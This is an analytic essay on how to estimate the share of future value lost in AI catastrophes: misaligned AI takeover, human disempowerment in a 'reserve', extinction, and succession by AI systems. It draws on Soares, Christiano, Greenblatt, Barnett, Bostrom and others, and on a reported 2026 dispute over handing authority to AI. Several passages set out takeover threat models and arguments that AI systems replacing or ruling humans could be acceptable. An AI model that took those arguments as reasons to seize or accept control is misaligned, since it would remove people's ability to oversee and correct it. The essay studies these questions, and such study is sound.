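In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) sees little reason to sort outcomes into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. Recovery is a matter of probability, and even a setback like the 2008 financial crisis might slightly raise the risk of early extinction. This objection is persuasive when the aim is to measure losses. A 30% chance of recovery raises the expected value of the future after a disaster, so the loss share already reflects it without a separate test. The permanence condition can still be used to decide which events to call existential catastrophes,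 but a total of expected losses should include the sadist's victims.

### Naming the event and the date

An estimate of AI catastrophe should name an event that people could recognize without first agreeing on its value. Carlsmith's estimate is a good example because it separates the premise that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070 from the premise that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who rejects the second premise can still use the probability of the first.

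Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* is harder to use. He gives a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" in the next 100 years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of AI failure that this figure might cover, including systems that faithfully serve a power-hungry ruler. Ord also gives a 1 in 50 chance for "other" human-caused risks, which include dystopias. A dictatorship that relied on AI could belong in either category, so anyone adding the two figures might count it twice or leave it out.

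The estimate also needs a date from which to measure the loss. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* argues for using the point of no return, when people lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk. This may come years before AI systems visibly take control. In one example, the point has passed while a superhuman AI is still confined, because nobody knows how to make such systems safe and other developers will soon release their own. Suppose the future is worth 100 in 2030, 10 after the point of no return in 2035, and 5 after a visible takeover in 2040. The loss from the takeover is then 95% if measured from 2030, but 50% if measured from just before the takeover.

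There may be no single point of no return. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden AI takeover with a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. If ten disruptions each destroy a quarter of the remaining expected value, together they destroy about 94%, but none of them alone would be an existential catastrophe, even with a threshold of 50%. A forecaster can instead treat the whole process as one event with a start date and an end date. Greaves's version with objective chances already has this form, because it compares expected value at two times. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes forecasts of gradual disempowerment as rather unlikely to come true. If that is right, such a process is less probable, but its loss would be measured in the same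 way.

The loss from a takeover already includes whatever is likely to follow it. The forecaster in the earlier example gives AI takeover a 10% chance and extinction a 6% chance, and believes that extinction would come only through a takeover. Suppose the survivors in the other 4% would have a future worth half the reference value. A takeover then loses 80% of the reference value on average, and the expected loss is 10% × 80% = 8%. Counting by final outcome gives the same answer, since 6% × 100% + 4% × 50% = 8%. Adding a separate 6% for extinction would give 14%, which counts the loss from extinction twice.

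Losses from futures that don't overlap can be added. Sienicki and Sienicki treat gradual, permanent disempowerment that happens without their specified AI catastrophe as a separate branch of probability. If the same forecaster also saw a 5% chance of gradual disempowerment without a takeover, with a loss share of 50%, that would add 2.5 percentage points and bring the expected loss to 10.5%.

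## How much is lost if humans die out, or survive without power?

Extinction without successors has a loss share of 100% by definition, because Greaves uses painless extinction as the benchmark for every other loss. The figure is therefore not evidence of how bad extinction would be, or even of whether it would be bad.

The loss also depends on what dies out. Greaves starts with the extinction of the human species, which she thinks would probably be far worse than the loss of any other species. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than members of most other species, and only humans are intelligent enough to have a realistic chance of settling other planets. She counts only premature extinction, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. Successors with the same intelligence and sentience count as survivors wherever they live, because they could leave an uninhabitable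 Earth for equally good settlements elsewhere. Greaves therefore arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This excludes unrelated alien civilizations because she is interested in the absolute amount of value lost, not the proportion of all the value in the universe.

Human extinction can therefore have a loss share below 100%. Greaves adds that even non-sentient AI systems might kill everyone and then create many other beings with good lives. A future controlled by AI systems could be worth a great deal or nothing, and the comparisons below use an assumed value of zero.

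### Humans as giant pandas

An AI system that took over might keep humans much as people keep giant pandas. Pandas survive partly because people protect their forests and breed them in captivity. A panda may be safe and well fed, but pandas have no say in how much forest there will be in a hundred years.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, argues that permanent disempowerment is likely if AI development continues on its current path. People make farm animals suffer because they want something from them, but a superintelligent AI would have no use for humans and so no such reason to treat them badly. If it cared about humans even slightly, it could give them excellent lives using a trivial share of its resources. But they would have only a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 billion galaxies that the essay considers reachable.

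On a total view, the value of a future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so the loss depends on how many people there could have been. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) calculate in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that ten billion people per century on Earth for a million years would make 10<sup>14</sup> lives. They estimate that a civilization that spread across the Solar System could have 10<sup>27</sup>, and one that spread across the Milky Way 10<sup>36</sup>, even without digital minds. Averaging over such possibilities, they put the expected number of future lives at 10<sup>24</sup> or more. They also use a low estimate of 10<sup>18</sup>, and a restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> for people who rule out both space settlement and digital minds.

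Suppose AI systems kill all eight billion people in one takeover, while in another they let everyone live out a natural life but allow no more children. On a total view, the difference between the two is at most eight billion lives. That is 0.008% of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, so the second takeover still has a loss share of at least 99.992%.

However, humans kept in a reserve, as pandas are, could have children, and the reserve might last a long time. The table shows what share of all future lives the survivors and their descendants would make up.

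| Who survives | If 10<sup>14</sup> future lives were possible | If 10<sup>18</sup> | If 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion people, with no descendants | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 125 million | 1 in 125 trillion |
| Ten million people per century for a million years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Ten billion people per century for a million years | All of them | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

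With 10<sup>24</sup> lives at stake, humans who kept the whole Earth but nothing else would still lose 99.99999999% of the future's value. Even if everyone on Earth were a thousand times happier than people in a free future, their lives would have only one ten-millionth of that future's value.

But if humanity would never have left the Earth, humans who keep the whole planet lose nothing by this measure. On a total view, the two takeovers are almost equally bad only if the future could have extended far beyond the Earth or the reserve is small.

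The larger estimates also depend on remote possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds at least 10<sup>32</sup> to the expected number of lives, which far outweighs the contribution of likelier, smaller futures. They give the restricted estimate because they sympathize with readers who don't want their conclusions to depend on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios. Someone who shares that worry has a good reason to give the reserve a loss share well below 100%.

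Writers on AI takeover haven't settled how bad human disempowerment would be. Carlsmith accepts that people could dispute whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly sets aside the questions of how undesirable disempowerment would be and whether some forms might be desirable.

### Would AI systems let people live?

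Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI system with no concern for humans would kill them. It could use the energy in living things, and if it built collectors around the Sun, the Earth would freeze. Humans who had already built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and killing them would be easier than guarding against that. Soares compares people with horses, whose numbers collapsed after cars arrived and which survive because some humans like them.

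In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, not 99%. He guessed that an AI system would gain only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals and other causes that bring them no material benefit. Even a very weak preference for keeping humans alive could therefore be enough for an AI system to spare them. Christiano thought the most likely reason for humans to die was a war between AI systems, in which a few days' delay could make one side lose its share of everything.

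In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made a more detailed estimate. If misaligned AI systems take over, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that every human dies. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Expected deaths are therefore 25% + 75% × 35%, or about half of everyone alive.

Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from AI systems building industry so fast that they make the Earth uninhabitable. Sparing people would probably delay this expansion by less than a month. He thinks AI systems might accept the delay because they care about humans a little, or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward them for keeping humans alive. He gives about an 85% chance that AI systems have at least a small motive of this kind and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance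 that it saves people from the expansion. But the motive might not save people from AI systems that find it easier to take over by killing most of the population, or that want people dead.

These numbers are guesses about systems that nobody has built, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. He also thinks that whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% shouldn't much affect what people do. The arithmetic supports this on a total view with a large future, because if extinction loses 100% and the reserve loses 99.99999999%, the average loss from a takeover is practically the same at either probability.

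Soares replied that he and Greenblatt agreed on the main point, that an AI system that escaped human control would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humans as something like zoo animals. In the discussion of his own essay, he had written that he hadn't thought much about whether humans would end up in an alien zoo, on a spare asteroid or dead. He thought the difference didn't matter much compared with losing the resources of the reachable universe. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, compares survival to drinking poison and being saved by a miracle cure that leaves you paralyzed from the neck down.

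A commenter on Soares's essay objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Anyone who tells them that they will almost certainly die should therefore have good grounds for saying so, even if the speaker cares mainly about the galaxies. Soares doubted that people would still feel this way after careful reflection, but he gave no evidence. His reply and Greenblatt's agreement with it answer the objection only for people who already give weight to future generations.

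### Counting the people alive now

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. People who are never born can't be worse off, so Greaves and MacAskill describe extinction on such views as "at worst neutral" in itself. Someone with this view might see little to regret if everyone freely stopped having children and humanity died out over a century. An AI takeover that killed eight billion people would still be terrible on this view, because of the harm to those who died.

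Extinction still has a loss share of 100% on Greaves's formula, because even a painless extinction ends every present life. But the loss now includes only the remaining years of the eight billion people alive today, and excludes the 10<sup>24</sup> who might have followed. If AI systems keep everyone alive and well, the loss share could be close to zero.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what someone with this outlook should think about building superintelligence. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will die eventually without it. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability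 *x* of disaster, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. These are break-even points for life expectancy. Bostrom then considers whether waiting would make the launch safer. In many of his later models, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it.

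On the same figures, a takeover that kills everyone loses 1,400 years of life per person, or 100%, compared with a future in which AI goes well. In the panda case, nobody loses any life expectancy if the AI systems share their medicine. If they provide no new medicine, people live 40 more years and lose 1,360, or 97%, so surviving to an ordinary old age looks nearly as bad as being killed. Compared with a world without superintelligence, living those 40 years is no loss. Someone who values the next few decades more than the same number of years a millennium from now would also put the loss below 97%.

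In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible mixed view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

The descendants of the survivors raise a harder problem, because they would be different individuals from the people born into a free future. Some person-affecting views, which Greaves and MacAskill call "wide", pair everyone in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compare the two lives in each pair. Suppose 100 trillion people live on the reserve over time, each with a life half as good as their counterpart's in a free future. Compared with the free future, the reserve loses the equivalent of 50 trillion lives. Extinction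 loses at most eight billion, because only the people alive today have counterparts. But the reserve is better than extinction when the two are compared directly, since today's people get to live. No single set of loss shares can give the reserve a larger loss than extinction and also rank it as the better outcome.

### When suffering matters most

Suppose a free future would contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If both count equally, that future is worth 100 − 10 = 90. But someone who gives strong priority to reducing suffering might count a unit of suffering 20 times as much as a unit of happiness. The future is then worth 100 − 200 = −100, and extinction, valued at 0, would be an improvement of 100.

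The reserve would contain less happiness and less suffering than a free future. With 1 unit of happiness and 0.01 units of suffering, it would be worth 0.8, slightly better than extinction; with 0.1 units of suffering, it would be worth −1, slightly worse. As on the total view, extinction and survival in a reserve are close in value, but now both are far better than freedom. Someone who objects to what humans do to other animals might reach a similar ranking, since people confined to a reserve might do much less harm.

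Not everyone who holds such views would welcome an AI takeover. Greaves expects that many of them would still consider a lasting totalitarian takeover a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill add that AI systems might build a vast civilization of their own, and that improving it would then be worthwhile even for people who think the future will be bad on balance.

### A second figure for deaths

Suppose two forecasters each give AI takeover a 10% chance, but one expects the AI systems to kill everyone and the other expects them to leave everyone in comfort on Earth. If 10<sup>24</sup> lives are at stake, their expected losses on a total view are 10% and 9.999999999%, which are practically the same. Yet the first forecast implies 800 million expected deaths and the second implies none, a difference most people would want to know about first. If a takeover would kill half of everyone, as Greenblatt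 estimates, the expected deaths would be 400 million.

Publishing expected deaths next to the expected loss would show the difference and give people with person-affecting views a number they can use. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small survey on a forum for effective altruists, similarly had separate questions about mass death and about disempowerment without mass death. The median answer was 15% for each, from about a dozen people or fewer. About 80% of the 21 people who answered another question didn't consider disempowerment to be doom. Someone who used the majority's definition and reported only a "P(doom)" of 15% would omit an equally likely outcome that others regard as an existential catastrophe.

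The expected number of deaths doesn't show how likely extinction is. It is four billion if half of humanity is certain to die, and the same if there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that nobody does. On a total view, the second prospect is far worse, provided that the survivors in the first can rebuild. Forecasters should therefore also give the probability of extinction, as Greenblatt does.

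Forecasters would also need to say which deaths they are counting. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI systems that took over but shared their medicine might prevent many of those deaths. Greenblatt defines extinction after a takeover as every human dying within 300 years because of it. He also counts someone as dead if AI systems scan their brain and run a digital copy against their considered wishes. A forecaster who regards the copy as a survivor would report fewer deaths from the same events.

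A death count cannot measure the loss of power itself. On a total view, the reserve is bad because so many people are never born, and the powerlessness of those who are born does not matter in itself. If the AI systems let the reserve expand until happy, powerless humans filled the galaxies, the loss share and the number of deaths could both be zero. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than well-being could count as an existential catastrophe. A forecaster who thinks self-government matters apart from well-being has to include it in the loss share explicitly.

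*Quick polls on AGI doom* describes two AI takeovers in which nobody dies and human welfare rises rapidly, but the AI stops humans from settling space. In one, the AI runs a surveillance state, and in the other it interferes as little as possible. If 10<sup>24</sup> lives are at stake, both have a loss share of almost exactly 100% on a total view, so a forecaster would have to describe how the survivors live to tell them apart.

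## How much is lost if AI systems take humanity's place?

On a total view, confining humans to the Earth loses almost all future value only if the AI systems in charge do nothing valuable with the rest of the universe. If those systems filled the galaxies with beings who lived well, the loss could be small, or there could even be a gain. Estimates of the loss range from about zero to more than 100%, so the value placed on what the AI systems do affects the scale more than any other value judgment.

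The estimate has three parts: whether the successors are conscious or matter morally for some other reason, whether they make things of value, and how their world compares with the one that humans would have run. A simple formula combines them:

loss share = 1 − (chance that the successors matter) × (value of their world if they do ÷ value of the human-run world)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors matter, and that if they do, their world would be 40% as good as one run by humans. Succession then preserves 50% × 40% = 20% of the value, and the loss share is 80%. If both numbers are 90%, succession preserves 81% and the loss share is 19%.

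| Chance that the successors matter | Loss if their world would be 10% as good | Loss if 40% as good | Loss if 90% as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 91% | 64% | 19% |

Someone who is almost sure that AI systems will be conscious can still expect 91% of future value to be lost if the systems would do little worthwhile with their resources.

The loss is measured as a share of what the human-run world would be worth, so expecting less of humanity makes the estimated loss smaller. Suppose the successors' world would be worth 0.04 on a scale where a best feasible future is worth 1. If the human-run world would be worth 0.10, as in MacAskill's example, the successors' world is 40% as good, a loss of 60%. If the human-run world would be worth 0.50, the successors' world is only 8% as good, a loss of 92%.

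The formula also assumes that successors who don't matter morally would create a worthless world. But Greaves points out that an AI system without feelings might still create many beings with good lives. If such a system's world would be 10% as good as the human-run one, the first example becomes 50% × 40% + 50% × 10% = 25%, and the loss share falls from 80% to 75%.

### A narrow target

MacAskill describes a prevailing approach to improving the future that assigns roughly zero value to both extinction and misaligned AI takeover. Misaligned AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't want. In 2022, Soares argued in detail for this low valuation, using seven ranked outcomes. The percentages below are converted from the odds he gave for a case he considers unrealistic, in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens or alien AI systems interfere.

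| Outcome | Meaning | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilizations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
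| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% |

Soares thinks a strong utopia is almost certain if humans build a superintelligence and succeed in aiming it at what they would ideally want. If they build a misaligned one, he gives about a 90% chance that the universe ends up with little or no conscious experience, and about a 10% chance of something better than nothing. He calls all these numbers rough and unstable.

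The ladder ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how much they differ in value. A weak utopia could contain anything from a small fraction of the potential value to just under 95% of it. The numbers for misaligned AI still give a rough lower limit on the loss share, which is at least 90% if the unconscious futures are worth nothing and the others are no better than the reference.

Soares begins with consciousness, which he suspects is an accident of human evolution and unnecessary for great intelligence. He imagines a time machine that takes random actions and resets time whenever the universe fails to fill up with paperclips. From outside, it would look like a brilliant planner that builds and defends factories, but it would have no thoughts or feelings. He is about 90% confident that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AI systems, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

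Soares makes a similar argument about values. Humans came to care about strangers because their ancestors depended on people outside their families, couldn't calculate what each favour was worth to them, and developed too quickly for natural selection to remove the excess kindness. Training AI systems to be good at tasks is a very different process. He therefore expects a misaligned AI to do worse with the universe than a random alien species would, and aliens to do worse than humans. By default, he expects the AI to fill the universe with "molecular squiggles", tiny structures that happen to satisfy whatever goal the training produced.

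Soares says machines can be people and hopes humanity will create some with desires very unlike its own, though his view may sound like prejudice against machines. He also denies that any standard of value exists outside minds. The standard people use has to come from human brains, but it can still include concern for others, just as a citizen of one country can oppose nationalism.

One reader of Soares's essay was surprised by his confidence that the result would be unconscious, and gave a 10% chance to conscious meh, 60% to unconscious meh and 30% to weak dystopia. Developers often train AI systems on goals that mean something to humans but aren't what humans really want, such as predicting what people will do. The resulting world might contain distorted versions of human concerns, including minds that suffer. If a weak dystopia is half as bad as the reference is good, and the other outcomes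 are worth nothing, the loss share is 100% + 30% × 50% = 115%.

### Would humans do better?

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett disputes both parts of Soares's account. Barnett asks whether someone who holds a total view should mind if "unaligned" AI systems, meaning those that don't share human preferences, take over.

Consciousness seems less of an accident to Barnett. Many people think that octopuses are conscious, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice, in animals whose brains share almost no structures, it may appear in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Most theories of consciousness also explain it through information processing that a computer could perform.

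AI systems also learn largely from human writing, so they will probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable. Even if their goals were strange, the world could still have value. To Barnett, a person's wish for a luxury watch seems no nobler than an AI system's wish to make a paperclip, and fulfilling either wish could satisfy a being whose satisfaction matters morally.

Barnett also argues that few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. Apart from having children, humans create conscious creatures mostly to use them, for example as meat. Barnett expects that humans with obedient AI systems would mainly use them to make themselves and their families richer. The number of conscious AI systems would then depend on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, and that would be much the same whether humans or AI systems were in charge. Barnett concludes that,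 on a total view, making AI systems share human preferences is plausibly about neutral. That implies a loss share near zero, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

The best reply is that by-products may be a poor source of value. Discussing his own essay on the subject, Christiano considered an AI system that has the goal of creating some object, where the objects happen to have valuable experiences. He doubted that this would produce much value, because nobody would be trying to make the experiences good. Greenblatt likewise expected economic production to account for only a minority of future beings.

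Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose each unit of resources yields 1 unit of value when spent on ordinary consumption and 1,000 when spent on deliberately trying to create the best possible lives. If humans spend 99% of their resources on consumption and 1% on creating good lives, their world is worth 0.99 + 10 = 10.99 per unit of resources. A world of AI systems that only consume is worth 1, which is a loss of 91%. The loss falls to 82% if the AI systems spend 0.1% of their resources on creating good lives, which makes their world worth about 2, and to zero if they spend 1%.

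On these assumptions, how much value is lost depends on whether the generous minority would be larger among humans or among their successors, and hardly at all on what the typical human or AI system wants. Barnett thinks AI systems could be more generous, since they would learn moral ideas from people and the human standard is low. Soares's view implies that AI systems would have no generous minority at all. Nobody can settle this by observing today's systems, because neither humans nor AI systems have yet controlled the resources of whole galaxies.

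Humans might also run their world badly. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. Suppose that in a human-run world, human lives are worth 100 and the lives of the AI systems that serve humans are worth −70 because those systems suffer. The reference value is then 30, and if AI successors create a world worth 24, only 20% of that value is lost. Dale and Saad add in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that it is far from obvious that AI systems ought to share human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. These arguments lower the reference value, but they are not reasons to expect AI systems to behave better.

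### "Compared to what?"

In an earlier online exchange, Greenblatt pressed Barnett to say exactly how much value an unaligned AI takeover would preserve. Greenblatt's own answer was that it might capture 10–30% of the value, which he called a lot. Barnett replied that the key question was "compared to what?" and gave four figures, stressing that he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers:

| AI future | Value, according to Barnett |
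|---|---|
| Aligned AI, built tomorrow | 100% |
| Aligned AI, built in 100 years | 50% |
| Unaligned AI, built in 100 years | 25% |
| Unaligned AI, built tomorrow | 15% |

Unaligned AI built tomorrow loses 85% of future value compared with aligned AI built tomorrow, and 70% compared with aligned AI built in 100 years. The 85% figure is within the 70–90% range that Greenblatt's answer implies, although the two men had seemed to disagree.

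The figures help explain why Barnett opposes long delays to AI. Suppose that waiting a century would guarantee aligned AI, and that he values this delayed outcome at 50%. He values aligned AI tomorrow at 100% and unaligned AI tomorrow at 15%, so if building AI tomorrow has a probability *p* of producing aligned AI, its expected value is 100% × *p* + 15% × (1 − *p*). This is greater than 50% whenever *p* is above about 41%. Another participant objected that a century's delay should lose almost no value, which seems right on a total view if the future is vast. Barnett explained that he values the people, communities and relationships that exist now, many of which will be gone in a hundred years.

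This probably also explains why Barnett can put the loss at 85% here and argue elsewhere that unaligned AI is roughly neutral on a total view. In the exchange he was reporting his own values, which give weight to people alive today. An 85% loss share from Barnett and one from Greenblatt may therefore measure different things.

In his 2018 essay, Christiano guessed that AI systems flourishing on their own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI, which makes the loss share 75%. He added that more thought could move the 25% down to zero or up to more than 90%, so his loss share could end up anywhere from under 10% to 100%.

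He also defined a "good successor" as an AI system he would rather give control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, that gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has a loss share below 10%. His average guess of 75% is far from meeting this standard, but an average can include some systems that meet it and many that are worthless.

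Christiano thinks optimists go wrong by comparing AI systems to children. He finds it just as accurate to compare them to companies, and asks readers to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximize its profits. Some of its machines might be conscious, which would be a reason to treat them well. But he separates whether an AI system can be harmed from whether it would be good for the system to get what it wants. An AI that can suffer may still want to do something pointless with the galaxies. He worries that companies will make systems that seem very sympathetic, and that people will then hand over the future to them out of kindness.

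Christiano describes a deliberately implausible plan to show that some unaligned systems might be good successors. In it, scientists simulate the evolution of life on a planet until a civilization appears, test whether its members are kind, and then give them control of the real world. The simulated people wouldn't share humanity's preferences, but they would have come from a similar history, so someone who thinks humans are nothing special should expect them to do about as well as humans would. Christiano would still rather build aligned AI, because people could choose such successors later, after more thought, but couldn't reverse a handover.

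### Successors that might be as good or better

Greaves's claim that replacement needn't be a catastrophe depends on the successors being sentient and intelligent, and she gives no probability that AI systems will be both.

The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in a 2017 defence of artificial replacement, arguing that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. He concluded that if engineers could someday create artificial beings with better lives than humans can have, humans should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to those beings. If a human life were worth 10 and an artificial one 30, and each needed the same resources, the loss share of replacement would be −200%, which is a gain.

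The argument is strongest on a crowded planet, where each human takes up room that a happier being could use. With a whole universe available, a human-run civilization could create the artificial beings and still keep the Earth for people. In a future with room for 10<sup>24</sup> lives, the people on Earth would take up about one ten-billionth of the places. Removing them would gain almost nothing, while keeping them would leave them able to correct mistakes about which beings really have good lives.

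Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error), defends succession on other grounds. In a 2025 interview he argued that humanity has no single government that could impose a common plan, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He concluded that succession to AI systems or augmented humans is inevitable, and that people could choose to see the successors as their offspring and be proud of them. The four premises concern what will happen, so they are consistent with a successor like Christiano's automated PepsiCo and don't support any particular loss share.

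Barnett accuses many opponents of succession of "human species preservationism", the view that the human species matters beyond the lives and preferences of the individuals in it. He thinks people with this view would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, and so accept billions of deaths, to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. He rejects the view because it discriminates by species. Someone who holds it can still use the scale, but would give succession a high loss share however happy the successors were. Others reply that value is always value to someone, and that humans are entitled to care about their own survival.

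Ord's definition of existential catastrophe allows for good successors because his "humanity" includes any new moral agents that humans create. If AI systems that could understand and act on moral reasons replaced humans and built a splendid civilization, humanity in this sense would have fulfilled its potential. People who disagree about whether AI will "end humanity" might therefore expect the same events. Some cases are still hard to classify under this broad meaning, such as an AI system that reasons well about morality but feels nothing, or one that feels a great deal but can't reason about morality.

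Carlsmith focuses on unintended disempowerment, and gives a 95% probability that it would be an existential catastrophe if his other five premises hold. This high figure is easier to defend because he focuses on accidents. People who deliberately created successors could spend decades studying candidates and reject most of them, but after an accident, whichever systems had escaped human control would determine the future.

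Carlsmith's 95% is the probability of a catastrophe, not the average loss. If a catastrophe means losing at least 90% of future value, and no outcome is better than the reference or worse than extinction, the average loss could be anywhere from about 86% to nearly 100%.

### AI rulers and human rulers

If AI systems don't take over, a dictator could instead use obedient ones to seize the world. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that this might be worse than AI takeover. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers choose what to reward in AI systems and can monitor them closely. An AI system of roughly human ability might therefore live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person.

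But the AI system that seizes the world wouldn't be a typical one, as Davidson recognizes. A takeover would be evidence that its training had failed. A human who took over wouldn't be typical either, since a kind person is less likely to try to become a dictator. So the fair comparison is between AI systems that take over and humans who take over.

Suppose that 80% of the advanced AI systems people might build are benign and would run a world 60% as good as the reference, while the rest would run one 5% as good. Before anything happens, the average for AI systems is 49%. Suppose also that 80% of humans are decent and would run a world 50% as good as the reference, while the rest would run one 5% as good. The average for humans is 41%, so the AI systems look better.

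Now suppose that a benign AI system has a 2% chance of taking over and a bad one has a 30% chance. Benign systems then account for only 21% of AI takeovers (0.016 ÷ 0.076), and the average value after an AI takeover is about 17%. Suppose also that, given the opportunity, a decent human has a 1% chance of seizing power and a cruel one has a 10% chance. Decent people then account for 29% of human takeovers, and the average value after a human takeover is about 18%, slightly higher than after an AI takeover.

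With other numbers, the order could stay the same. An AI system might take over because its training failed to make it obedient, even though it had learned to be kind. A person who wants absolute power may have a more worrying character than that AI. But a human ruler would almost certainly be conscious and enjoy some of the things other people enjoy, while an AI ruler might do neither. Davidson's argument gives good reason not to assume humans would be better rulers, but it doesn't establish how much value would be lost in an AI takeover.

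### Can the scale register consent?

Two histories could lead to the same flourishing civilization of AI systems. In one, people debate for a century whether to hand over control, then vote to do it. In the other, the AI systems seize control, and the last humans live out their lives in comfort. If the value of a future depends only on who lives in it and how well they live, the two histories have almost the same loss share, even though most people would see an enormous difference between them.

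Consent can affect the loss share indirectly, because it is evidence about what the successors are like. If people chose their successors carefully, there might be a 90% chance that the successors would matter morally and their world would be 90% as good, for a loss of 19%. If the systems took over without being chosen, 50% and 40% might be more reasonable, for a loss of 80%. Forecasters could therefore list chosen and unchosen succession as separate events, each with its own probability and loss share.

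A forecaster can also value self-government separately from well-being. Suppose AI rule would improve everyone's lives, so that the future had 110% of the well-being of a human-run one. Someone who thinks self-government adds another 20% to the value of the human-run future would still count AI rule as a loss, because the human-run future would be worth 120%. But this treats self-government as something people could give up in exchange for enough well-being, and many people believe they shouldn't.

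A dispute in November 2026 was about this belief. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. According to Mills, they reason that if AI systems prove better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

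Amodei answered the same day. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI systems governing society from AI systems completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

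The principle that humanity should never hand over self-government to AI systems is difficult to express as an amount of value. If self-government is worth 20% of the reference, a future that is 30% better in other ways outweighs it. Raising the 20% to 50% only means that the other improvements must be larger. A principle that allows no trade-offs is a rule about how people may act, and someone can follow it while agreeing that the forbidden future would be better. The handover could therefore be wrong under this principle even if the loss share were zero or negative.

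Amodei's distinction also leaves open how many tasks AI systems can take on before they are in effect governing. A society might agree to let them run its hospitals, then its power grid, then its central bank, without ever voting on the combined result.

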